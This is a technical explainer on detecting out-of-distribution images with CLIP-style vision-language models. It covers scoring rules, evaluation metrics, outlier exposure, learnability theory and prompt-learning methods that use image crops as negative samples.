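# Synthesising negative samples for out-of-distribution detection in vision-language models

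## Detecting unfamiliar images with a vision-language model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes. For example, a dog-breed classifier given a photograph of a wolf still returns a breed, most likely Siberian husky, and perhaps with high confidence. It should instead reject the photograph.

Vision-language models, which place images and texts in one feature space, have the same weakness. CLIP, the usual example, can sort images into any classes a user lists, but it assigns every image to one of them, even when none fits. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree being classified as a bird. One remedy is to train the model on negative samples, which are examples it should reject. Collecting real ones takes work,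 so researchers have tried using pieces of the training images, points in feature space, generated pictures and written text instead.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task for CLIP by the user's class names alone. An image is unfamiliar, or OOD, if it shows none of the known, or in-distribution (ID), classes, regardless of what the model's training data contained. A photo of a wolf can therefore be OOD even though CLIP's training data almost certainly contains wolves.

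### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors with the same number of dimensions (512 in CLIP-B/16, the version used for most results below). Training on 400 million image-text pairs moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify an image, the user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a husky", and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

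The image vector in this comparison is the global feature, a single summary of the whole picture. CLIP-B/16 also computes a feature for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. The model normally pools these patch features into the global feature, but if the pooling step is skipped, each one can be mapped into the text space and compared with "a photo of a husky" separately.

Ming and colleagues turned the similarities into a detector that needs no training, maximum concept matching (MCM). With $s_i$ for the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt of class $i$, and $K$ known classes, the score is

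$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the softmax, which converts the similarities into positive shares that add up to one. The temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax separates the shares, and Ming and colleagues use τ = 1. An image counts as known if its score reaches a threshold, and as unfamiliar otherwise.

This example uses three known classes, husky, beagle and poodle, and invented similarities of realistic size. A photograph of a husky has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to these classes. The exponentials are 1.350, 1.221 and 1.197, so the score is 1.350 / 3.768 = 0.358. The wolf has similarities of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21, so its score is 1.297 / 3.789 = 0.342. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector accepts the husky and rejects the wolf.

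Both scores are close to one third, the lowest value possible with three classes. At τ = 1 the exponentials are almost linear, and the score is roughly (1 + best similarity − average similarity) / K, so MCM measures how much better the best match is than the rest. At τ = 0.01, a value that other detectors use, the same similarities give 0.9999 for the husky and 0.946 for the wolf. The husky still scores higher, but anyone who read 0.946 as a probability would take the wolf for a husky.

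In *GL-MCM*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) compute the same softmax for every patch, take the highest value over all patches and classes, and add it to the global score with a weight (0.5 on ImageNet). They do this because many photographs of a known class also contain other things. Pictures of stretchers, for example, usually include people, who dilute the global feature, but a single patch may still match "stretcher" well.

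The energy score comes from ordinary classifiers. These produce a raw number, or logit, $f_i$ for each class before the softmax, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is again a temperature. Known images should have low energy, so detectors use −E as the score. The softmax keeps only differences between logits, whereas the energy retains their overall height. In one of their examples, a classifier of animals and vehicles gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a known image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, much easier to tell apart.

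The advantage does not necessarily carry over to CLIP. With the raw similarities above as logits and T = 1, the husky has a negative energy of 1.327 and the wolf has 1.332. This is the wrong order, and it occurs because the wolf's moderate similarities to all three breeds add up.

### Measuring a detector

Papers in this area often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better.

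Suppose five known images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and five unfamiliar ones score 0.70, 0.65, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. With only five known images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five unfamiliar images pass, so FPR95 is 40%. There are 25 pairs of one known and one unfamiliar image, and the known image scores higher in 23 of them, so AUROC is 92%. A single low-scoring known image can therefore produce a poor FPR95 alongside a respectable AUROC, and real detectors often show the same combination.

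Papers also follow different conventions for FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unfamiliar images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which would be 20% in the example. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### Prompts, learned prompts and generated pictures

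Since the prompts define the classes, their wording affects detection. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested changes to both the images and the class prompts. Noise and blur in the images mostly left AUROC stable, but AUROC tended to fall as reworded prompts moved further from the originals in CLIP's text space. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation, and it would be hard to predict which rewording does damage. They also claim that detection is vulnerable to corrupted text, but the evidence for this is weaker because the experiments varied the length and vocabulary of prompts and did not introduce typing errors or attacks. Ming and colleagues improved detection by averaging five phrasings per class, which cut FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2% with a larger CLIP model.

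Prompt learning replaces the hand-written wording with trained numbers. CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of "a photo of a" into a vector. CoOp (context optimisation), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces these vectors with adjustable ones and keeps the class name after them. Gradient descent then changes the adjustable vectors so that the training images match their own classes better, while CLIP itself stays frozen. Because so few numbers change, training needs only a few labelled images per class, usually 1, 4 or 16. This is the few-shot setting, whereas MCM is zero-shot and uses class names but no training images.

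Some negatives are images, which CLIP cannot generate but a text-to-image diffusion model can. The diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise mixed into a real image, given the noisy image, the noise level and a caption. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it predicts until a clean image remains. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that guide this process. Many systems predict the noise both with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, which makes the image match the prompt more closely. They often work on a compressed form of the image that a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, used CLIP's text encoder. Vectors that don't correspond to any written sentence can also steer Stable Diffusion.

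### The usual tests

Most studies take ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the known classes. The unfamiliar images come from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Texture (surface patterns). The first three supply about 10,000 images each and Texture about 5,600. Miyai and colleagues report these FPR95 figures for CLIP-B/16 in the GL-MCM paper:

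| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 30.9 | 37.6 | 44.7 | 57.8 | 42.7 |
| GL-MCM, zero-shot | 17.4 | 30.8 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 35.3 |
| CoOp, 16-shot, MCM score | 28.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 39.3 | 36.8 |
| CoOp, 16-shot, GL-MCM score | 16.9 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 30.0 |

Patch features help most on iNaturalist, but they can't replace the global feature, since the patch score alone has an average FPR95 of 73.6%. More than three quarters of CoOp's gain over MCM comes from Texture. On each of the other three sets, using 16,000 labelled images improves the result by less than three points, and on SUN by less than one.

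CLIP does well against detectors that use only images. Lee and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 32.9% for CLIP-B/16 on these four sets, compared with 52.6% for the best image-only method they tried. The comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because they modified the MCM score by adding prompts such as "an unrelated object" to the denominator, and the image-only models had trained only on ImageNet. CLIP has no lead on Texture, where CLIP-B/16 scored 47.4% and an image-only detector scored 47.0%.

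Ming and colleagues found that MCM's average FPR95 rose sharply with the number of known classes, from 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.6% with a hundred and 42.7% with all thousand. When they tested ten classes against twenty similar ones, including dogs against wolves, FPR95 was only 5.0%. So CLIP can distinguish a wolf from a dog when "dog" is one of ten broad classes. A long list of breeds is harder because it includes many more prompts that an image of a wolf could match closely.

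Results also depend on how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the known ones. Miyai and colleagues note in their survey that the four usual collections are far in meaning from ImageNet's classes, which may make them easy to detect. Researchers therefore separate near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes, from far-OOD images, which plainly do not. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the known images only in what they show, while far sets also differ visibly in style or domain. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule does not work well for a thousand diverse classes. In version 1.5 they instead grouped the ImageNet sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so near-OOD is harder on ImageNet partly by construction. The near group contains SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879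 hand-checked images). The far group contains iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O, a varied selection of web photographs.

Even so, the gap between far and near sets is large. The best score that Zhang and colleagues applied to a standard ImageNet classifier reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the far sets and 78.2% on the near ones. They found that zero-shot CLIP clearly beat a comparable classifier on the far sets, but they could draw no conclusion about the near sets because they had tried only two simple scores.

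More recent evidence is less kind to CLIP. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside the thousand classes. CLIP-B/16 had an FPR95 of 87.0% under the best of seven scores that use only the known class names. The strongest of eight vision-language models, SigLIP2-g among them, still accepted 71.8%. Human labellers had already mistaken these images for known classes, so the set is close to a worst case. It is also the case of the wolf among the huskies, and an average over iNaturalist and SUN gives little warning of it. (The older sets have labelling faults of their own, which distort the scores.)

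### What training on known classes leaves open

It would be natural to expect that more training on the known classes sharpens the border around them. The usual loss contains nothing to that effect. CoOp, like an ordinary classifier, minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the softmax share of the correct class $y$ for image $x$, and the average runs over labelled images of known classes. No wolf enters it. Two sets of learned prompt vectors can have the same loss on every training image and still give the wolf opposite scores, and gradient descent has no reason to prefer one to the other. The shares must also add up to one over the known classes, so "none of these" is not an available answer. As Liu and colleagues note, neural networks can be arbitrarily confident far away from their training data.

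Ming and colleagues trained a linear classification layer on the frozen image features of a larger CLIP model, using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 73.3% to 84.1%, but whether detection of unfamiliar images improved depended on the score used. Softmax confidence gave an FPR95 of 53.7%, much worse than the 38.2% that MCM achieved without training, while the energy score, applied to the same kind of trained layer, gave 29.4%.

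Negative samples put the missing term into the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{negatives}}\left[\text{penalty for confidence in any known class}\right]$$

with λ as the weight of the new term. Outlier exposure fills it with a collected set of real images of other things, and the synthetic methods fill it with examples they make themselves. In both cases the penalty acts directly only where the negatives lie. A model that has learned to reject brick walls and seascapes may still accept the wolf.

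## Real outliers as negatives, and what training on them teaches

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced outlier exposure (OE) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They took an image classifier that had already learned its known classes and trained it briefly on two streams of images at once: labelled images of those classes, and unlabelled images of other things. The loss is

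$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{outliers}}\left[H(U; f(x))\right], \qquad H(U; f(x)) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the softmax share of class $k$. The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a share of 1/K, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between it and the model's shares. $H$ is smallest, at log K, when all the shares are equal, and it grows without limit as any share approaches zero. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images, low enough that accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

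At τ = 0.01, CLIP gave the wolf photograph shares of 0.946 for husky, 0.047 for beagle and 0.006 for poodle. If the photograph were used as an outlier in training, its loss would be 2.72, above the minimum of log 3 = 1.10, and gradient descent would reduce the loss by making the shares more equal.

For their smaller classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing any that also appear in their known classes. With CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 photographs in ten classes) as the known data, training on these outliers raised the average AUROC over several unfamiliar sets from 89.3% to 97.8%. With ImageNet pictures as outliers, the average for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene rose from 66.5% to 90.6%. The outliers did not have to resemble the test images. For example, a classifier of house-number digits became better at rejecting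 emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers.

### A flat prediction or "none of these"

Outlier exposure asks for a flat prediction, in which no known class stands out. The alternative is to give the model another answer. A classifier gets an extra class, and a CLIP detector gets an extra prompt that competes with those of the known classes. With $s_0$ for the image's similarity to the extra prompt, the share of "none of these" is

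$$p(\text{none} \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and the loss on a negative is −log p(none | x). If the wolf has a similarity of 0.24 to the extra prompt, the share at τ = 0.01 is 0.11 and the loss is 2.18. Training that raises the similarity to 0.28 increases the share to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.13. Meanwhile the wolf can go on looking more like a husky than a poodle, which a flat prediction would forbid. This seems a better fit for CLIP, whose similarities are meant to reflect such resemblances.

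The extra prompt also makes it easy to work out what training teaches. Write $g(x)$ for the model's probability that image $x$ is known, and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{neg}}(x)$ for how densely the known images and the negatives lie around $x$. With equal weight on the two groups, the part of the loss that concerns known against negative is, at each $x$,

$$p_{\text{in}}(x)\left[-\log g(x)\right] + p_{\text{neg}}(x)\left[-\log(1-g(x))\right]$$

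Setting the derivative with respect to $g(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{in}}/g = p_{\text{neg}}/(1-g)$, so the ideal detector is

$$g^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{neg}}(x)}$$

This formula does not depend on the unfamiliar images the detector will later be given, so for given known data, only the choice of negatives determines what the detector rejects. Weighting the negatives by λ multiplies $p_{\text{neg}}$ by λ, which moves the point where $g^*$ crosses one half but does not change how it ranks images.

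Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that many methods estimate the same quantities. An extra class, a separate known-or-not classifier and the energy-based training of Liu and colleagues, which pushes energy down on known images and up on negatives, all lead to a ranking by $g^*$ in the ideal case. A flat prediction leads to something slightly different. Its ideal share for class $y$ is

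$$f^*_y(x) = g^*(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1-g^*(x)}{K}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ if the image is known. The usual score is the highest of these shares, so it mixes two questions: whether the image is known, and whether its class is clear. If an image fits all the known classes equally well, the score is 1/K whatever the value of $g^*$. A puppy that is plainly a dog but could be any of the listed breeds would get the lowest possible score.

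These formulas hold for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited training data. A frozen CLIP with a single trained prompt can learn only simple decision boundaries, so at best it will roughly approximate the ratio.

The methods performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way. The average FPR95 over five settings was 60.8% without negatives, and between 18.4% and 19.6% with outlier exposure, an extra class, or an output that shared the classifier's network and predicted whether an input was known. Hendrycks and colleagues had found an extra class less competitive, but differences in training may explain that.

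### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number. The known inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the negatives follow N(3,1). The ideal detector is then

$$g^*(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{3x-4.5}}$$

which crosses one half at 1.5. An input of −6 is extremely unusual, since only about one known input in a billion lies that low. Yet the detector accepts it with near certainty, and $g^*(-6)$ is within two ten-billionths of 1. Training has taught the detector to reject large numbers, and −6 is not large.

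If the negatives are instead spread evenly from −10 to 10, their density is 0.05 throughout that range. The cuts fall near ±2.04, where known inputs have the same density, and $g^*(-6)$ drops to about 0.0000001. At 11 there are no negatives, but the density of known inputs is tiny but above zero, so the formula gives exactly 1 and the detector accepts the input. Choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, as FPR95 requires, moves the cuts only slightly, to 1.64 in the first case and ±1.96 in the second.

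Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that training on negatives spread evenly over every possible input leads to a ranking by $p_{\text{in}}$ alone. This works poorly for images, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and learning to tell photographs from static does little to help a model tell one kind of photograph from another. Estimating the density directly does not solve the problem either. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a model that had learned the density of CIFAR-10 images and found that it tended to give images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing, and outlier exposure raised it to 75.8%.

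### When detection is learnable at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether enough known data could make the choice of negatives unnecessary. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, gets ever closer to the best possible error as the data grow. The algorithm must do so for every combination of known and unfamiliar distributions it might face, and at a rate that holds for all of them.

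The one-dimensional example shows how this can fail. Suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar, and these follow either N(3,1) or N(−3,1). The best cut is at 1.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second, with an error of 6.7% either way. But the known data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the cuts. The safest compromise, with cuts at ±1.73, has an error of 9.3%, which more known data will not reduce.

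Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if any combination of distributions is possible, including those that overlap. Even without overlap, it may not be learnable by models of limited capacity. They also give a condition for learnability when the known data come from one of finitely many distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each known distribution, a single detector must be close to the best for every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it. Far-OOD detection is learnable with suitable models if the unfamiliar images are at least a minimum distance from the known ones, but near-OOD detection may not be, because the two groups may overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so the problem does not come from fixing a threshold.

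Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They allow the number of training examples needed to depend on the distribution, with no common upper limit. Detection is then learnable if known and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a minimum distance. The detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example, since nothing there can be unfamiliar, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all known inputs. Separation without a minimum distance is not enough, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

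These theorems concern training on known data alone, so using negatives does not contradict them. Training with negatives adds the assumption that future unfamiliar images will lie roughly where the negatives do. How well a kind of negative works depends largely on how likely that assumption is to hold.

### Four tests for a negative

The first requirement is that the negatives lie near the known classes. If the negatives in the example move from N(3,1) to N(8,1), the threshold moves from 1.5 to 4, and an input of 3.5 is accepted as in-distribution.

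Negatives also need to cover the many ways an input can be unfamiliar, and the input at −6 shows what happens when they don't. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from CIFAR-100, a companion set with a hundred other classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure on which higher is better, was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 from Tiny Images worked almost as well as many more. Nearness and coverage can also conflict. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection of the hardest unfamiliar images improved, but detection of plain noise became slightly worse.

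Ma, Zhu and colleagues also found that more varied outliers improve detection (*Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, 2023). They trained classifiers on synthetic sets of only ten images per class. AUROC was 63.4% without outliers, 66.3% with house numbers as the only outliers and 70.1% with 300,000 varied images as outliers.

Mislabelled negatives do the most harm when they are concentrated. Suppose a fifth of the evenly spread negatives are a random sample of known inputs. The ideal detector becomes less confident, and its highest value falls from 0.89 to 0.77, but the cuts stay at ±2.04. If that fifth instead lies entirely between 0.75 and 1.25, the detector rejects every input in that range, including 12% of the known inputs. Similarly, a collection of "other animals" that contains many beagles would make the detector reject beagles. Synthetic negatives carry the same risk. Ma and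 colleagues warn that a corrupted copy of a known image is still a known image if the corruption preserves its meaning.

Lastly, a negative should carry no giveaway, meaning a feature that identifies the negatives but that real unfamiliar images lack. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to known images and using the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new unfamiliar images. The density ratio explains why. All the negatives are noisy, so $p_{\text{neg}}$ is practically zero at any clean photograph, and the ideal detector accepts a clean wolf as readily as a clean husky. (Images of pure noise did somewhat better for Ma and colleagues' weak classifiers, with about half the gain of varied photographs.)

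Real photographs can have giveaways too, such as the way a dataset's creators resized or compressed them. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, a large set of web photographs, as negatives and obtained these FPR95 figures:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | No negatives | Flat prediction | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
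| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5 | 47.4 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 |

Training with the negatives made the detection of faces almost perfect, but in three of the four near-OOD results it made detection worse than training without them. The two CIFAR sets come from the same parent collection, and OpenImages does not. A likely explanation is that the models partly learned to recognise CIFAR pictures regardless of what they show. Resemblance between the classes could explain why detection failed to improve, but it less easily explains why detection got worse. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger, that a model picks up low-level differences between datasets and ignores their content.

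### From collecting outliers to making them

Most pictures in a large collection are poor negatives because they are too easy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore mine the collection for hard ones. Before each round of training, they draw 400,000 pictures at random, sort them by the share that the current model gives to "none of these", and keep 100,000. A setting $q$ determines where in the list the selection starts. At $q$ = 0 it takes the pictures that the model finds most like the known classes, and a higher $q$ skips that fraction of the list first. Training also includes small adversarial changes to the pixels, which make the detector harder to fool. The average FPR95 depended strongly on $q$:

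| Known classes | q = 0 | q = 0.125 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 38.6 |

The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers but not for the CIFAR sets, because the outlier collection, Tiny Images, contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures. A few mislabelled negatives scattered through a huge collection may do little damage, but sorting by difficulty puts them at the top of the list. When Chen and colleagues switched to a shrunken version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, $q$ = 0, which selects the hardest outliers, became the best setting throughout, and the CIFAR-100 figure fell to 15.5%. Choosing $q$ is also difficult, since 0.5 did best on their validation images for CIFAR-100 but 0.125 did better on the test sets.

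Mining of this kind relies on the model's current border, which may be in the wrong place early in training. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead maintains a probability distribution over possible borders. A border is a weight vector $w$, and an image with features $\phi(x)$ lies close to it if $w^\top\phi(x)$ is near zero. In each round, POEM draws one $w$ at random from the distribution, selects the outliers closest to that border, trains on them and then updates the distribution. Borders that seem less likely are sometimes drawn too, so the selection explores more of the collection. This reduced FPR95 by 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100, in relative terms, compared with always picking the outliers that look hardest.

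A collection that contains known classes needs a different remedy. Peng and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known data and Tiny ImageNet, which includes some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, as an unlabelled pool. Ordinary outlier exposure on this pool gave an FPR95 of 50.5%, worse than the 46.0% of a classifier trained without it.

Their method first trains on the labelled images alone and records each one's negative energy, which is higher for images that are similar to the model's training data. It then uses these scores to divide the pool into three groups. Images that score above 90% of the labelled images join the known classes under their predicted labels, those below the 30th percentile become negatives, and the method discards the rest. It repeats the division as training proceeds, then trains again on the final selection.

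FPR95 fell to 13.1%. Without the discarded group it was 20.5%, and without the outlier loss in the final training it was 29.0%, so both the selection and the negatives contributed. On CIFAR-100 the improvement over ordinary outlier exposure was smaller, from 80.1% to 60.4%. Because the model sorts its own training data, a wolf that already scores highly will be discarded, or even added to the training set with the label "husky". The filter may therefore remove some of the nearest and most useful negatives along with the mislabelled ones.

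Selection cannot supply negatives that the collection lacks. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, alter some of the outliers to extend it. They calculate how each pixel affects the outlier loss, shift it slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeat:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{OE}}(f(x^{(t)}))\right)\right]$$

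Here α is the step size, $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ is the penalty for a prediction that is not flat, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the total change within a limit ε. A higher penalty means that the model has become more confident in some known class, so the altered picture has moved closer to the border. Training then pushes the model towards a flat prediction on that picture as well. In experiments mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues report a lower average FPR95 than methods that only select outliers. Because the changes are small, a picture of a mushroom still shows a mushroom, which leaves little risk of a mislabelled negative but also means that the method cannot turn it into a picture of something else, such as a wolf.

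## Crops of training images as negatives

All the methods above start with a collection of other images. Without one, the training images themselves can supply negatives. A photograph of a husky usually also contains snow, a fence or someone's boots, and a crop that shows only those things can serve as a negative. Making such a crop takes very little computation.

Random cropping cannot tell the boots from the dog, so a text prompt does the sorting. For a training image of class $y$, the method cuts out random rectangles $c$ and scores each one with the frozen model:

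$$s(c) = \cos\left(I(c),\ T(\text{"a photo of a } y\text{"})\right)$$

where $I$ and $T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The lowest-scoring crops become negatives. The highest-scoring ones become positives and keep the label $y$.

This rule ranks the crops of each photograph only against each other, with no absolute similarity threshold for a negative. Suppose six crops of a husky in a snowfield have these (invented) similarities to "a photo of a husky": whole dog 0.30, face 0.29, torso 0.26, ear 0.23, snow 0.17 and sky 0.15. The rule correctly selects the two lowest, snow and sky, as negatives. In a close-up portrait where the dog fills the frame, the similarities might range from 0.30 for the face to 0.24 for a patch of fur and 0.23 for an ear. The rule would then select the fur and the ear as negatives, although both are parts of the husky.

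### ID-like prompt learning

Bai, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the unfamiliar images hardest to detect share features with a known class, as a wolf does with a husky. They therefore look for crops of training images that contain some features of the class but too few to count as an example of it.

The ID-like method makes 256 random crops of each training image and keeps the 32 that CLIP scores highest as positives and the 32 it scores lowest as negatives. With four images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CLIP scores about a million crops, and 128,000 of them become negatives. With CLIP frozen, training then adjusts one prompt per known class, which retains the class name, and 100 negative prompts, which start from random vectors and contain no class name.

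Write $s_k$ for an image's similarity to the prompt of known class $k$ and $n_c$ for its similarity to negative prompt $c$. The two sums

$$A(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}, \qquad B(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{100} e^{n_c/\tau}$$

give the detection score

$$S(x) = \frac{A(x)}{A(x)+B(x)}$$

This is the share of all known classes together. With a single negative prompt, it would be one minus the share of "none of these" from the previous section. The loss has three terms:

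$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positives}}\left[-\log \frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{A+B}\right] + 0.3\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{negatives}}\left[\log S\right] + 0.2\, L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term trains the model to classify the positive crops correctly, and the second lowers the score of the negatives. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of negative prompts. Without this term, all 100 negative prompts might converge because they share one objective.

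The second term is unusual. The standard choice would be −log(1 − S), and Bai and colleagues tried that too, but found that log S trained the prompts better. They suggest that the standard form mainly raises the similarity between negatives and negative prompts, while theirs mainly lowers the similarity between negatives and known classes. The derivatives do not support this. Both forms depend only on $u = \log(A/B)$, so for any one crop they push every similarity in the same direction and in the same proportions. They differ in strength:

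$$\frac{d}{du}\left[-\log(1-S)\right] = S, \qquad \frac{d}{du}\left[\log S\right] = 1-S$$

For a crop that the model still takes for a known class, with S = 0.9, the standard form pushes with strength 0.9 and the log S form in ID-like with only 0.1. For a crop that the model already rejects, with S = 0.1, the strengths are reversed. The log S form therefore gives little weight to the hardest negatives. It also gives little weight to mislabelled ones, such as the husky's ear, which may be why it worked better.

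Performance depends heavily on how the score combines the prompts. The 2023 version of *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares three ways of scoring after four-shot training, in an ablation that Bai and colleagues left out of the published version. The MCM score over the known prompts alone gave an average FPR95 of 49.3%, worse than the 44.5% that MCM reaches on the same test sets with no training. Including the negative prompts in the softmax lowered it to 42.5%, and switching to $S$ lowered it to 26.1%. $S$ probably helps because it adds up the shares of the known classes. If a photograph could equally well be a husky or a malamute, each breed may get a share of 0.45, so the highest share is low but the sum is 0.9.

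### Local-Prompt

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Local-Prompt*, select crops in the same way but train on patch features. They target unfamiliar images that look like a known class overall and differ only in one region, so that the global feature hides the difference. In one of their examples, a detector based on global features mistook an icebreaker for an ocean liner.

The method makes 24 crops of each image and keeps eight as positives and one as a negative, so each pass through the four-shot training set uses 4,000 negatives. The hand-written prompts stay frozen and are used to rank the crops and compute the global part of the score. Training instead adjusts one local prompt for each known class and 300 local negative prompts.

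For each local prompt, the loss uses only the patches that match it best. Let $a_i$ be the sum of the 50 largest values of $e^{\text{similarity}/T}$ between the crop's 196 patches and the prompt of class $i$, and let $b_m$ be the same quantity for negative prompt $m$. Then

$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\log \frac{a_y}{\sum_i a_i + \sum_m b_m}, \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = -\log \frac{\sum_m b_m}{\sum_i a_i + \sum_m b_m}$$

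and the total is $L_{\text{pos}} + 5L_{\text{neg}} + 0.5L_{\text{div}}$, with the same kind of diversity term as in ID-like. Since each prompt has its own 50 patches, a crop that is half dog and half snow can match the husky prompt on one half and a negative prompt on the other.

The regional score extends GL-MCM, which adds the best single patch to the global score:

$$S_{\text{regional}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + \text{mean of the 10 highest}\ \frac{e^{s_{i,h}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{j,h}/T} + \sum_m e^{n_{m,h}/T}}$$

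Here $s_{i,h}$ and $n_{m,h}$ are the similarities of patch $h$ to known class $i$ and negative prompt $m$. Averaging over ten patches makes the score less dependent on a single accidental match, and the negative prompts in the denominator can lower the known-class share for a patch that looks like sky or grass. In 16-shot tests, this score outperformed MCM and GL-MCM when all three used the same trained prompts, and including the negative prompts improved it further.

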